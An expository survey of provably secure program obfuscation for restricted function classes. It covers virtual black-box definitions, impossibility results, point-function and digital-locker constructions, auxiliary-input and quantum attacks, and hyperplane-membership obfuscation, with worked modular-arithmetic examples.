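# Provable obfuscation of restricted function classes, from point functions and hyperplanes to classifiers

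## What it means to obfuscate a program, and which programs leave something to hide

Program obfuscation rewrites a computer program into a form that anyone can run but nobody can usefully read. Software vendors do it informally by renaming variables, tangling the control flow and adding useless instructions, but a patient analyst can usually work out what the original program did. Cryptographers want obfuscation that is provably secure. In the 1976 paper that proposed public-key cryptography, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman imagined a "one-way compiler" that would turn a readable encryption program into an incomprehensible one, so that its owner could publish it without showing anyone how to decrypt. A group of theorists proved in 2001 that no such compiler can work for every program, but cryptographers have built provably secure obfuscators for a few narrow families of programs. It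 is harder to determine how far those families extend and whether they include the decision trees and classifiers of machine learning.

A program that checks a password holds a secret string x and, on input y, answers 1 if y equals x and 0 otherwise. Cryptographers call this a point function because it accepts exactly one point. If the code stores x as plain text, anyone who reads it can log in. Even a perfectly obfuscated version must accept the right password, so anyone who has the code can try guesses until one works. The code should not otherwise reveal anything about the password, such as its first letter or whether it contains a digit. In *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, Wee (2005) aims to ensure that someone who sees the obfuscated password can do little better than a dictionary attack, which tries likely passwords one after another.

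### Three conditions and a simulator

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues turned this intuition into a definition in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), first presented in 2001. They treat programs mostly as circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a fixed input length. An obfuscator O for a class of circuits is a randomised algorithm that takes a circuit C from the class and outputs a circuit O(C), subject to three conditions.

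The new circuit has to compute the same function as the old one, though later authors often allow a tiny probability of failure. It may be larger than the old one, but only by a polynomial factor, a condition known as polynomial slowdown. Without that limit, a complete table of the program's answers would count as an obfuscation, even though the table for a 128-bit input would have 2^128 rows.

The remaining condition, virtual black-box (VBB) security, carries all the weight. Canetti, Rothblum and Varia, in *Obfuscation of Hyperplane Membership*, explain it with two worlds. In the real world an attacker A holds the obfuscated code and tries to work out one bit about the program, for instance whether the password starts with a vowel. In an imaginary world people can hand out oracles: sealed boxes that answer any query with the program's output and show nothing else. A second algorithm, the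 simulator S, lives in that world and has only the box. The obfuscator is VBB-secure if for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S that does about as well. In symbols, with n for the size of the circuit and S^C for "S with oracle access to C":

For every C in the class: |Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(n) = 1]| ≤ α(n)

Here α is a negligible function, one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or one over any other polynomial. S may depend on A, but the same S must work for every circuit in the class. The simulator is a proof device that nobody runs. Because S matches A using only queries, whatever A gets from the code is also available from queries.

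The definition limits A to one bit of output to avoid a problem with an earlier definition by Satoshi Hada, which let the attacker output anything. As Boyle, Chung and Pass explain in *On Extractability Obfuscation*, such an attacker can simply output the code it received. The simulator must then produce equivalent code from queries alone, which it can do only if queries are enough to reconstruct the program. Wee proved a similar result for the definition above when attackers may output more than one bit. The one-bit version still covers every yes/no fact about the program, but security for single bits does not obviously imply security for whole strings. This matters when an attacker wants to find an input that the program accepts.

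### Random programs, and how random they must be

VBB as just stated has to hold for every program in the class, including the one whose password is all zeros. Average-case VBB, also called distributional VBB, gives the same guarantee for a program drawn at random from a stated distribution. The formula is the same, except that the probabilities are also taken over the choice of C, and the attacker's bit has to match some chosen yes/no fact about C.

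That is enough for much of cryptography. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, point out that the programs people want to obfuscate usually contain a secret key, and that users pick keys at random anyway. Hofheinz, Malone-Lee and Stam, in *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes*, consider a smartcard issuer that selects a signing key and wires it into the card. Passwords fit less well because people choose predictable ones.

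Wee illustrates the difference with an attacker who wants to know whether an n-bit password x begins with n − 3 log n zeros. Only n³ strings do, so the attacker runs the obfuscated program on each of them and checks whether it ever accepts. Under worst-case VBB, the simulator needs a comparable number of queries to produce the same answer. If x comes from a distribution with enough randomness, the answer is "no" except with negligible probability, so the simulator can output "no" without any queries. This makes the average-case definition easier to satisfy, but that definition gives no guarantee to a user who chose a string of zeros.

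"Enough randomness" has a precise measure, min-entropy. For a random secret X it is

H∞(X) = −log₂ (max over x of Pr[X = x]),

so k bits of min-entropy mean that the best single guess succeeds with probability 2^−k. A uniformly random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits. If one person in a hundred chooses 1234, the figure drops to 6.6 bits or less, however inventive the other ninety-nine are, because the measure looks only at the likeliest value. Proofs about obfuscation typically need the min-entropy to grow faster than the logarithm of the security parameter, the number that sets the sizes of keys and secrets. A single guess then succeeds with negligible probability.

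Sometimes a secret only needs to look random. A value has k bits of pseudo-entropy if no efficient observer can tell it apart from a value with k bits of min-entropy. If a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into 10,000 bits, the result has at most 128 bits of min-entropy but 10,000 bits of pseudo-entropy.

All of these figures depend on what the attacker already knows, called auxiliary input. In an example from Goldwasser and Kalai, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. Later she gives him another for messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, so each is dependent auxiliary input to an attack on the other, and the guarantee for the travel program should still hold when Bob has the recruiting program too. If Bob also works for Carol, who has a separate key, her program is independent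 auxiliary input to an attack on Alice's. Formally, auxiliary input is independent if it is fixed before the program is drawn.

For a password, the auxiliary input might be the owner's date of birth or a leaked copy of an older password. Only the entropy that remains given this information counts. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, state their requirement in this conditional form. They also discuss an attacker who holds the output of a one-way permutation on the secret, a scrambling that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. That output determines the secret, so no pseudo-entropy is left, yet nobody can efficiently recover the secret from it. Such a secret is called computationally unpredictable, and proofs that cover it need an extra assumption.

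### No obfuscator for everything

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves VBB for all programs. Their core argument uses two small programs that share two random secrets, α and β. Program C outputs β on input α and a string of zeros on every other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone with code for both can feed C to D and get a 1, even if the code is garbled, because garbled C still computes the same function. Anyone with only oracle access to the two programs gets zeros from C unless they guess α, and has no code to feed to D. Barak and colleagues then join C and D into one program with a switch. (For circuits this takes more work, since the obfuscated C may be too long to fit into D's input.) The example is contrived, but under standard assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, it fits into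 threshold circuits of constant depth, so limiting the programs' computing power is not enough by itself to make obfuscation possible. If the adversary also has auxiliary input, some more natural programs cannot be obfuscated either. Goldwasser and Kalai show this, for instance, for certain programs that sign a puzzle only for a user who supplies its solution.

Researchers responded in two ways. Some weakened the goal to indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which guarantees only that obfuscations of two equal-sized circuits with the same behaviour look alike. The first candidate for all circuits appeared in 2013, and iO has found many uses inside other cryptographic schemes. However, its guarantee is hard to interpret for the owner of one particular program. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, in *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* (2014), observe that the unobfuscatable functions of the 2001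 paper have valid iO obfuscations from which anyone can still recover the secret. Other researchers kept VBB, often in its average-case form, and looked for restricted classes of programs where it holds.

### When queries reveal everything, and when they reveal nothing

VBB is easy for the class of tests "is x less than c?", where c is a secret 64-bit threshold. Ganesh, Carbin and Rinard (2012) note in *Cryptographic Path Hardening* that binary search finds c from the answers alone. Each query halves the range, so 64 queries are enough. A class is learnable if some efficient algorithm can reconstruct any of its functions from the answers to queries.

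Learnable classes trivially have VBB obfuscators, as Barak, Goldreich and colleagues remark. The obfuscator runs the learning algorithm on the program and publishes the output. That output depends only on the program's answers, so the simulator can run the same algorithm against its oracle, obtain the same code, and give it to the attacker. This proof needs no assumptions, but the obfuscator doesn't protect c, because anyone who runs the program can find it. A VBB theorem is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anything stays secret, which also depends on how much the queries reveal.

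Evasive classes are at the other end. A class is evasive if, for every fixed input x, a program C drawn at random from the class accepts x with negligible probability. Password checks with uniformly random n-bit passwords are evasive, since each accepts a fixed input with probability 2^−n. An attacker who makes a trillion guesses at a 128-bit password succeeds with probability about 2^−88. Threshold tests are not evasive, because a randomly drawn test accepts an input in the middle of the range about half the time.

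The simulator's oracle is useless for an evasive program. In the lecture notes *Compute-and-Compare Obfuscation*, Liu (2025) replaces it with one that answers 0 to every query, a change that with overwhelming probability nobody will notice. The simulator must therefore match the attacker while knowing only the program's size and the distribution it came from, which is possible only if the obfuscated code tells the attacker nothing more. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues show that a simple simulator then suffices. It draws a fresh program from the same class, obfuscates it, and runs the attacker on the result. The attacker's output bit is as good a guess about the real program as it would have been if the attacker had been given the real program's obfuscated code. VBB is a meaningful requirement for evasive programs because no leak can be justified as something the simulator could have learned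 from queries.

An obfuscator for evasive programs is input-hiding if an efficient attacker, given O(C) for a random C, has only a negligible probability of finding an input that C accepts. An input-hiding obfuscator need not satisfy VBB. For example, a password checker that prints the first bit of the password next to otherwise well-hidden code violates VBB but can still be input-hiding. VBB may not imply input-hiding either, because a program with a vast number of accepted inputs might leak one of them without revealing any yes/no fact about itself. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues give an example of this that rests on an unproved assumption. Average-case VBB does imply input-hiding when every program in an evasive class accepts only a few inputs, as a password checker does.

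Most programs people run lie between these two ends. A spam filter accepts many messages and rejects many others, so queries reveal part of how it works, and how much they leave hidden depends on the filter.

### What use is a program that always says no?

If an evasive program is obfuscated securely, nobody who reads its code can find an input that it accepts. To such a reader, the program might as well be the constant 0. Why, then, does the obfuscated program need to be correct?

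Wichs and Zirdelis raise the question and answer that users of the same code differ in what they know. The password's owner knows x, so x has no entropy for the owner, who needs the program to accept it but does not need it kept secret. For a stranger, x is close to random, so secrecy matters and correctness does not.

Barak, Bitansky and colleagues motivate their work with a less familiar example, a software patch. A publisher discovers that its software misbehaves on a rare set of inputs and writes a patch that tests each input and blocks the bad ones. Most computers may take months to install the patch, and meanwhile an attacker can read it, learn a bad input, and use that input against every machine that has not yet updated. Obfuscating the patch would prevent the attacker from learning a bad input from it. The patch would still block a bad input sent by somebody who had found the bug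 independently and so already knew one. The publisher needs the obfuscation to be input-hiding, because a single bad input is enough for an attack.

The scenario comes from Ganesh and colleagues, who based it on a real case. Version 5.3.3 of PHP, a language that runs on many web servers, went into an endless loop on some machines when converting the decimal number 2.2250738585072011e-308. Before the official fix, administrators publicly recommended a filter that rejected any request containing "2250738585072011". The filter worked, but anyone who read it could learn how to hang an unprotected server. Ganesh and colleagues propose shipping only a hash of that string, a value computed from it that is hard to reverse. The filter hashes every 16-character stretch of the incoming request and compares the result with the stored hash.

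They reckon that an attacker would have to invert the hash or guess a 128-bit string, which greatly overstates the difficulty. Sixteen characters take up 128 bits of storage, but an attacker who knows that the bug concerns decimal numbers has only 10^16 strings of digits to try, about 53 bits' worth. At ten billion hashes a second, the search takes less than twelve days. It would probably take minutes, because the number that triggers the bug differs only in the last digit from 2.2250738585072014e-308, the smallest normal number in double-precision arithmetic. That constant ships with every C compiler, and anyone hunting for a bug in number conversion would try numbers near it early on. Even a flawless hash would not protect the string, because its min-entropy is low given what an attacker would know.

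### What the proofs assume

Security proofs for obfuscators are conditional. They show that anyone who can break the obfuscator can also solve a problem that people have tried hard, and failed, to solve. Three such problems come up repeatedly.

Let g be a generator of a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together. The decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption is that, given g, g^a and g^b for random exponents a and b, nobody can efficiently distinguish g^(ab) from a random element of the group. Obfuscation often needs a stronger variant, because the exponent encodes a secret and secrets are rarely uniformly random. In the version that Canetti and colleagues describe, one exponent may come from any distribution whose min-entropy grows faster than a logarithm.

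Learning with errors (LWE) is a problem about noisy linear equations. An instance consists of a public random matrix A and the vector sA + e modulo an integer q, where s is a secret vector and e is a vector of small random errors. The assumption is that sA + e looks uniformly random, even to someone who knows A. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would easily recover s. Ring-LWE is a more compact version that uses polynomials instead of vectors and matrices. Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the same kind of problem modulo 2, where noise flips each answer with some fixed probability below one half.

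Some proofs also assume an idealised model. In the random oracle model, every party, including the attacker, can query a perfectly random function, which is replaced by a real hash function when the scheme is built. That substitution is a heuristic, and Barak, Goldreich and colleagues cite contrived protocols that are secure with the random function but insecure with every real one. In the generic group model, the attacker can multiply group elements and test them for equality but cannot see or exploit how a computer represents them. Canetti and colleagues prove that their new assumption holds in this model, which rules out one type of attack, and offer the proof as evidence that the assumption is plausible. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues write that, as far as they know, security proofs for obfuscators that treat group operations as calls to an oracle have no immediate bearing on security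 in the real world, where the attacker sees the actual numbers.

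## Testing equality with a hidden value: point functions

Login systems have long stored a hash of each password instead of the password itself. Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation*, observed that this practice is already a provably secure obfuscation of the password check if the hash function behaves like a random oracle R. To hide the test "is y equal to x?", the obfuscator computes ρ = R(x) and publishes a program that contains only ρ. On input y, the program accepts if R(y) = ρ. If R's outputs are, say, three times as long as the password, with overwhelming probability no wrong password hashes to ρ.

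In the proof, the simulator answers the attacker's oracle queries itself. It first gives the attacker a random string as ρ. When the attacker asks for R(y), the simulator uses its own sealed box to check whether y is the password. If so, it returns ρ; otherwise, it returns a fresh random string. The attacker cannot detect the substitution, because ρ has no connection to x until somebody asks for R(x). The simulation works for every password, weak or strong, and reproduces everything the attacker sees, not just one output bit.

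However, nobody can change SHA-512's outputs during an attack, so the proof does not carry over to a real hash function. A proof without the oracle has to assume a property that a real function might have.

### Why a one-way function is not enough

Canetti's 1997 paper *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* poses the problem using the example of a newspaper puzzle. Alice wants to print a short string next to her puzzle so that readers can check their solutions. The string should help readers no more than phoning an editor who says only "right" or "wrong".

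A one-way function is not enough to hide the solution, because its definition guarantees only that nobody can recover the whole input. If g is one-way, then so is f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, g(x₂)), since inverting f means inverting g, but f reveals half of the solution. A deterministic function that hides every individual bit still leaks information, because its output is itself a new fact about the input. If Alice uses the same solution in two puzzles, for example, readers can see that the two strings match. Lynn and colleagues' unsalted hash has this flaw even with a perfect random oracle.

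Wee explains why other standard tools are not enough. A commitment scheme, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, hides whether it contains all zeros or all ones, but a password checker must tell those two passwords apart. A pseudorandom generator seeded with the password is guaranteed to be secure only if the password is uniformly random.

Canetti's remedy is to randomise the hash. Each time somebody hashes x, the function draws a fresh random r and includes it in the output. A separate procedure checks whether a given y matches. Unix systems already mixed a random "salt" into stored passwords in a similar way.

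### A pair of group elements

The construction uses a prime p = 2q + 1, where q is also prime, and the group of squares modulo p, which has q elements. To hide a secret number x smaller than q, the obfuscator picks a random element r of the group, other than 1, and publishes the pair (r, r^x). The program tests a guess y by checking whether r^y equals r^x. For example, with p = 23, r = 4 and x = 7, the program stores (4, 8), because 4^7 leaves remainder 8 when divided by 23. A guess of 5 gives 12, so the program rejects it. Every element of the group except 1 generates the whole group, so different exponents below q give different powers and the program never gives a wrong answer. For longer secrets, the obfuscator first applies a collision-resistant hash, meaning a hash for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

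Anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could recover x from the pair. Even if that problem is hard, the pair could still leak partial information about x, so Canetti relies on three versions of DDH. The ordinary version, with uniformly random exponents, protects uniformly random secrets. The stronger version, which requires only that one exponent have enough min-entropy, gives a form of VBB for every x. The strongest version also gives the attacker side information about that exponent, as long as computing the exponent from that information remains infeasible, and yields security with auxiliary input.

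An assumption about random exponents can also protect one particular password. Fix an attacker, and call a value x leaky if the attacker's output bit on (r, r^x) is noticeably more or less likely to be 1 than on a pair made from a random secret. If there were more than polynomially many leaky values, a random one among them would have enough min-entropy for the stronger DDH assumption to apply, and the attacker would violate it. So each attacker has only a short list of leaky values. The simulator has that list built in and tries every entry on its sealed box. If the box accepts an entry, that entry is the password, and the simulator can run the attacker on a genuine obfuscation. Otherwise it runs the attacker on an obfuscation of a random value.

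Canetti could not refute the stronger assumptions and pointed out that engineers already relied on something similar. They commonly used 1,024-bit primes with exponents of only 200 bits, which amounts to fixing the other 824 bits at zero. In *Point-Function Obfuscation*, Bellare and Stepanovs write that calling the version with auxiliary input a construction "is a bit of a stretch", because its security restates the assumption.

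The order in which the values are chosen also matters. *Same Point Composable and Nonmalleable Obfuscated Point Functions*, by Fenteany and Fuller, describes a related scheme that used one fixed generator g for everybody and whose security relied on the assumption that g^x, g^(x²) and further powers look random for any high-entropy x. Bartusek, Ma and Zhandry refuted this assumption in 2019. Once g is fixed, some high-entropy distributions contain only values x for which most bits of g^x are the same, so g^x does not look random. The pair (r, r^x) avoids this attack because r is drawn after x.

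### Parities of an iterated permutation

Wee replaced the group with a general assumption. It says that there is an easily computed permutation π of the n-bit strings and a constant c such that any circuit of size s can invert π on at most s^c of the 2^n strings. The bound has to grow with s because a larger circuit can store a larger table of answers.

The obfuscator computes a chain of 3n strings, x, π(x), π(π(x)) and so on. For each string it draws a fresh random string τ and computes the parity of the chain string's bits at the positions where τ has a 1. It publishes the τ's and the parities. To test y, the program builds the chain from y and compares its parities with the published ones. A wrong y matches each parity with probability one half and all of them with probability 2^−3n. For a 128-bit password, the published data take up about six kilobytes. A more compact version picks the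 τ's by a random walk on a graph, and its size grows only in proportion to n.

The proof again bounds the number of leaky values. An attacker who can distinguish the parities from coin tosses must be able to predict the parity of some string in the chain from the next string. Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who can predict random parities of a string better than chance can reconstruct the string. The attacker can therefore compute that string from the next one, which means inverting π. If there were too many leaky values, a small circuit would invert π at too many points.

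Both proofs establish a weaker property than strict VBB, which requires one simulator with negligible error. In these proofs, the simulator depends on the desired error bound ε, and its size is polynomial in the attacker's size and 1/ε. It grows as ε shrinks because a stricter standard for "noticeably" makes the list of leaky values longer. Wee considers this an acceptable reading of "learns nothing" and notes that the impossibility theorem for general programs still holds under the relaxed definition. The simulator must also receive the list as advice, since nobody knows how to compute it from the attacker's code.

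Canetti and Dakdouk raise a more practical objection in *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*. The definition allows an obfuscator to print the secret in plain text whenever it is one of the first n strings in alphabetical order, because a simulator has time to try n strings. By the same reasoning, it allows an obfuscator to reveal the secret whenever it is one of the n most popular passwords.

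### How strong must the assumption be?

A function is one-way in the ordinary sense if inverting it takes more than polynomial effort. Wee assumes that inverting π takes almost as much effort as trying all 2^n inputs. He proves that a truly random permutation meets this standard, but real permutations have structure that can make them easier to invert. Exponentiation modulo a fixed prime, a standard candidate for a one-way permutation, does not meet the standard. A small circuit can store the discrete logarithms of the first n primes and then invert the function on every number that factors completely into those primes, and there are far more than polynomially many such numbers. Drawing a new prime for each obfuscation makes the stored table useless, and Wee's theorem also covers permutations chosen at random in this way.

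An assumption nearly as strong is necessary. Circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. Suppose an algorithm solved it in time that grew more slowly than any exponential in the number of inputs, apart from a polynomial factor for the circuit's size. Consider n-bit passwords in which slightly more than log n bits are free and the rest are zero. An attacker could fix the zeros in the obfuscated program and use the algorithm to decide whether an accepted input starts with 1. Because so few bits are free, this would take polynomial time. A simulator would have to search more candidates than it can query in polynomial time. Any obfuscator that protects every password therefore implies that no such algorithm exists, which is far more than most cryptography needs to assume.

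The requirement weakens when the secret has more entropy. Bellare and Stepanovs build an obfuscator from deterministic public-key encryption, which always encrypts a message to the same ciphertext. The obfuscator encrypts the secret k, publishes the public key and the ciphertext, and discards the decryption key. The program encrypts each guess and compares the result with the published ciphertext. With known encryption schemes, this is secure under LWE, among other standard assumptions, if the attacker's best chance of guessing k is smaller than 2^(−n^δ) for some constant δ > 0. This condition excludes secrets with only slightly more than log n bits of entropy.

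They also show how iO can hide what a leaky one-way function reveals. Given an injective one-way function F, one can write a program that accepts k′ when F(k′) equals the stored value F(k), and apply iO to it. This program differs from one that always rejects only on the input k. Boyle, Chung and Pass proved that when two programs differ on so few inputs, anyone who can tell their iO obfuscations apart can also find an input where they differ. Here that means finding k, which is infeasible because F is one-way. So the obfuscated program looks like an obfuscation of the always-rejecting program, which contains no secret, even if F itself exposes half of k. This requires F to be one-way on secrets drawn from the distribution in question, while ordinary one-wayness covers only uniformly random ones.

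### Measured speeds, and the cost of guessing

In *Practical Implementations of Program Obfuscators for Point Functions*, Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues programmed several of these constructions in 2016 and timed them on ordinary servers. Where they report several settings, the table gives the one with the fastest check.

| Obfuscator | Basis of the proof | Storage | Time to check one input |
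|---|---|---|---|
| Salted SHA-512 | random oracle | 128 bytes | 0.0002 s |
| Pair (r, r^x), 2,048-bit numbers | DDH | under 1 MB | 0.0139 s |
| Deterministic encryption | decisional residuosity, a relative of factoring | under 2.4 MB | 0.10 s |
| Iterated permutation | discrete logarithms | 220 MB | 12.1 s |
| Lattice, matrix stored | learning with rounding | 3.05 GB | 2.5 s |
| Lattice, matrix rebuilt from a seed | the same, with a public seed | 68 bytes | 7.6 s |

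Most of the storage for the pair and for the iterated permutation holds precomputed powers that speed up the check. Learning with rounding is a variant of LWE that rounds the results instead of adding random errors.

The theorems behind these programs cover fewer secrets than a reader might infer from the table. The implemented pair relies on ordinary DDH, so it protects only secrets that are close to uniformly random. The residuosity scheme needs a secret whose min-entropy exceeds the length of the scheme's modulus by 256 bits. With a 2,048-bit modulus, the secret needs 2,304 bits of min-entropy, more than any password has. For the iterated permutation, Di Crescenzo and colleagues use exponentiation modulo a random prime and cite the ordinary discrete-logarithm assumption. Wee's theorem, however, requires the much stronger assumption about how many points a small circuit can invert.

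None of the constructions can protect a guessable password, because anyone who holds the program can try candidates. At the measured speeds, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes two seconds against the salted hash and a little over two minutes against the pair. With the iterated permutation it takes 34 hours if the attacker runs the honest program, which computes the whole chain before it compares anything. An attacker who compares bit by bit can stop at the first mismatch, on average after two of the 6,144 steps, which cuts the time to about 40 seconds. Against the lattice version with a stored matrix, an attacker can discard almost every wrong guess in microseconds by computing one of the 285,707 rows.

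### Releasing a message: the digital locker

A point function with multi-bit output returns a message m on the one accepted input and nothing useful on any other. Canetti and Dakdouk call an obfuscated program of this kind a digital locker, and give the example of Firefox's password manager, which protects a user's website credentials with one master password. Ordinary encryption assumes a uniformly random key, but a locker should also work with a key that a person made up, so that learning anything about m takes at least as much work as searching for the key.

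Lynn and colleagues give a short construction that uses a random oracle. The obfuscator chooses a random r, hashes x together with r, and splits the output into two halves. It stores r, the first half as a check value, and the second half XORed with m. Anyone with the right x can recompute the second half and remove it to recover m.

Canetti and Dakdouk build a locker using only point-function obfuscators. The first entry is an obfuscation of x that serves as a check value. Each later entry encodes one bit of m, using a fresh obfuscation of x for a 1 and an obfuscation of a new random value for a 0. For the message 101, the locker contains obfuscated tests for x, x, a random value, and x. A user enters a password, and if the check value accepts it, the user runs the remaining tests on it in order, reading "accept" as 1 and "reject" as 0. The entries should all look alike to anyone who doesn't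 know x. A 128-bit message needs 129 entries, or about 66 kilobytes when each is a pair of 2,048-bit numbers.

A locker can contain many obfuscations of the same x, and an obfuscator that is secure for one copy may not be secure for many. Canetti and Dakdouk show this by modifying any secure point obfuscator to also publish a random string and the parity of the bits of x at the positions the string selects. One such parity does no harm, by the Goldreich-Levin theorem. But each copy gives a new linear equation in the bits of x, and with slightly more than n copies, Gaussian elimination recovers all of x.

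Wee's obfuscator is vulnerable without any sabotage, because the first bit it publishes is already a parity of x. If someone builds a locker from it, an attacker who knows that the message contains a run of 140 ones can extract a 128-bit password. *On the Limits of Point Function Obfuscation* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2006) describes a related failure, in which a circuit can be obfuscated securely with a random oracle but not when Wee's construction replaces the oracle.

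The pair (r, r^x) behaves much better, because anyone can raise both elements to the same random power s and obtain (r^s, r^(sx)), a fresh obfuscation of the same secret. An attacker therefore learns nothing from extra copies that he could have made himself. Under the stronger DDH assumption, a locker built from such pairs hides any message that does not depend on the password.

Canetti and Dakdouk explain why messages that do depend on the password are harder to handle. The usual proof takes several obfuscations of an unknown x and builds a locker from them. If the message is x itself, for instance, this doesn't work, because which entries should be real depends on the unknown x. An obfuscator that stays secure for any collection of secrets, however they are related, is sufficient. Such composable point obfuscators exist if and only if composable lockers do. Bitansky and Canetti later proved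 that the pair is composable under a still stronger Diffie-Hellman assumption, but their simulator has unlimited computing time and is restricted only in its number of queries.

Composability also lets a program test for several secret points. Each point is obfuscated separately, the results are stored in random order, and the program accepts when any of them does. If each obfuscation is a locker, every password can release its own message.

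Chaining lockers so that each correct password opens the next stage lets an attacker break the passwords one at a time. Lynn and colleagues illustrate this with a document behind five passwords, each drawn from 10,000 possibilities. Breaking the chain takes at most 50,000 attempts, while guessing all five passwords together would take up to 10^20. A designer should therefore test all the passwords together wherever the application allows.

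Lockers do not prevent tampering either. Anyone can turn (r, r^x) into a valid obfuscation of x + 1, without knowing x, by multiplying the second element by r. Bartusek, Ma and Zhandry designed an obfuscator that resists such changes. Its first component is a random number a and g raised to the power ax + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵. Fenteany and Fuller show that this obfuscator is insecure when the same x is obfuscated twice. Dividing one power of g by the other cancels the higher powers of x and leaves g^((a₁−a₂)x). Anyone can then compute g^x, which need not look random when g is fixed. Their version randomises more of the powers and remains secure for a number of copies that the designer sets in advance.

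### What the attacker already knows

Goldwasser and Kalai proved that every point-function obfuscator remains secure when the attacker has independent auxiliary input. Dependent auxiliary input is more dangerous, as their attack on Wee's construction shows. Let R be a random string, and suppose the attacker receives x ⊕ R, π(x) ⊕ R, and so on for every string in the chain. The attack assumes, without proof, that nobody can compute x from this masked list alone. The obfuscated program contains a parity of each string in the chain. The attacker adds this bit to the same parity of the corresponding masked string, which cancels the chain string and leaves a parity of R. With 3n such equations, the attacker solves for R and recovers x from x ⊕ R.

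A more general obstacle applies to lockers. According to Bellare and Stepanovs, Brzuska and Mittelbach proved that if iO exists, no multi-bit point obfuscator is secure against every auxiliary input that leaves the password infeasible to compute. The argument resembles the proof that general obfuscation is impossible. Let m be a random message and G a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its input. The auxiliary input is a program T, obfuscated with iO, that contains the password x and the value G(m). T runs its input program on x, applies G to the result, and accepts if it obtains G(m). An attacker who runs T on the locker learns whether the locker contains m or an unrelated message, which a secure locker should hide.

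T does not reveal the password. If a truly random string replaced G(m), no efficient attacker could tell, because G is pseudorandom. But hardly any random string is an output of G, so T would almost certainly reject every input, and iO would make it indistinguishable from a program that always rejects and contains no password. The argument requires a long released message, since G needs a long random seed. The theorem therefore does not rule out obfuscators for plain point functions with auxiliary input, but it does rule out composable ones, because they would yield lockers.

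When this theorem appeared in 2014, iO candidates rested on new and fragile assumptions, so the theorem could be read as evidence against either fully general lockers or iO. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years, including LPN. If those assumptions hold, a fully general locker cannot exist. A locker built from a real hash function also fails to be fully general, because T can run it like any other program.

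This does not break the lockers people use, since an attacker would need a specially made program with the victim's password inside. But a security proof for a locker must now specify which auxiliary input it allows. One natural condition is that the password keep real min-entropy given everything the attacker knows. T violates this condition because it determines x completely, even though nobody can extract x from it. A system that publishes several obfuscated programs containing the same password also violates it, and that danger is more plausible.

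### Quantum attackers

A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could efficiently compute discrete logarithms and so recover x from the pair (r, r^x), however much entropy x had. It could also break the residuosity-based implementation by factoring the modulus. The iterated-exponentiation program publishes only one bit per step, so Shor's algorithm would break the assumption behind its security proof but give no known efficient way to recover the secret. Against a good hash function, the best general attack is Grover's search, which finds a random 128-bit password in about 2^64 steps. Grover's search works against every point-function obfuscator, since the attacker can run the obfuscated program on a quantum computer. Di Crescenzo and colleagues included the lattice constructions because they expect these to resist other quantum attacks.

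Quantum computing also changes what point-function obfuscation implies. On ordinary computers, it yields a one-way function that takes the secret and the obfuscator's random bits as input and outputs the obfuscated program. A quantum obfuscator can instead get its randomness by measuring a quantum state, which leaves no random bits to use as input. Barhoush and Behera (2026), in *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions*, describe a hypothetical quantum device and prove that, if everyone had access to it, secure point-function obfuscators would exist but one-way functions would not, even ones that need a quantum computer to evaluate. The obfuscated programs are still ordinary strings of bits, and the security guarantee covers a single program without dependent auxiliary input.

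The result rules out any general method of building a one-way function from a point-function obfuscator used only as a black box. Barhoush and Behera also prove that point-function obfuscation implies a weaker kind of hardness, in which a quantum algorithm can generate puzzles with their solutions and anyone with a quantum computer can check a proposed solution, but nobody can efficiently find one from the puzzle alone.

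## Testing membership in a hidden hyperplane

A point function accepts one input. In 2010 Canetti and colleagues obfuscated programs that accept an enormous number of inputs, namely all the solutions of one secret linear equation. The secret is a vector a = (a₁, …, a_d) of numbers modulo a large prime p. On input x, a vector of the same length, the program computes the inner product

⟨a, x⟩ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_dx_d (mod p)

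and accepts if the result is 0. The accepted vectors form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. An equation with a constant term, such as a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = b, fits the same format if the owner appends −b to the secret vector and users append a 1 to their inputs. (Wichs and Zirdelis later hid affine tests like this one under LWE, using the compute-and-compare method described further on.)

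The prime p has to be large. If p were 11, anyone could find the ratio a₂/a₁ by trying the input (y, −1, 0) for all eleven values of y, because the program accepts when a₁y = a₂. Eleven more queries would give a₃/a₁. These two ratios determine the plane, since multiplying a by a non-zero constant does not change which inputs satisfy the equation. With a 256-bit prime this search is infeasible, and a fixed non-zero input lies on a random hyperplane with probability about 2^−256. The class is then evasive except at the zero vector, which lies on every hyperplane.

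### One group element per coordinate

The construction needs a group with p elements. The obfuscator picks a random generator g and publishes the d values g^(a₁), …, g^(a_d). To test x, the user raises each published value to the matching coordinate of x and multiplies the results. The product is g^⟨a, x⟩, which is the identity exactly when the inner product is 0 modulo p. The program therefore never gives a wrong answer.

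For example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 form a group of 11 elements. With g = 2 and the secret a = (3, 5, 4), the published values are 8, 9 and 16. The input x = (1, 1, 9) is on the plane because 3 + 5 + 36 = 44 is a multiple of 11. A user who sees only the published values computes 8 · 9 · 16⁹ modulo 23. Since 16⁹ leaves remainder 8, the product reduces to 8 · 9 · 8 = 576, which leaves remainder 1, so the program accepts. On input (1, 1, 1), the product leaves remainder 2, so the program rejects.

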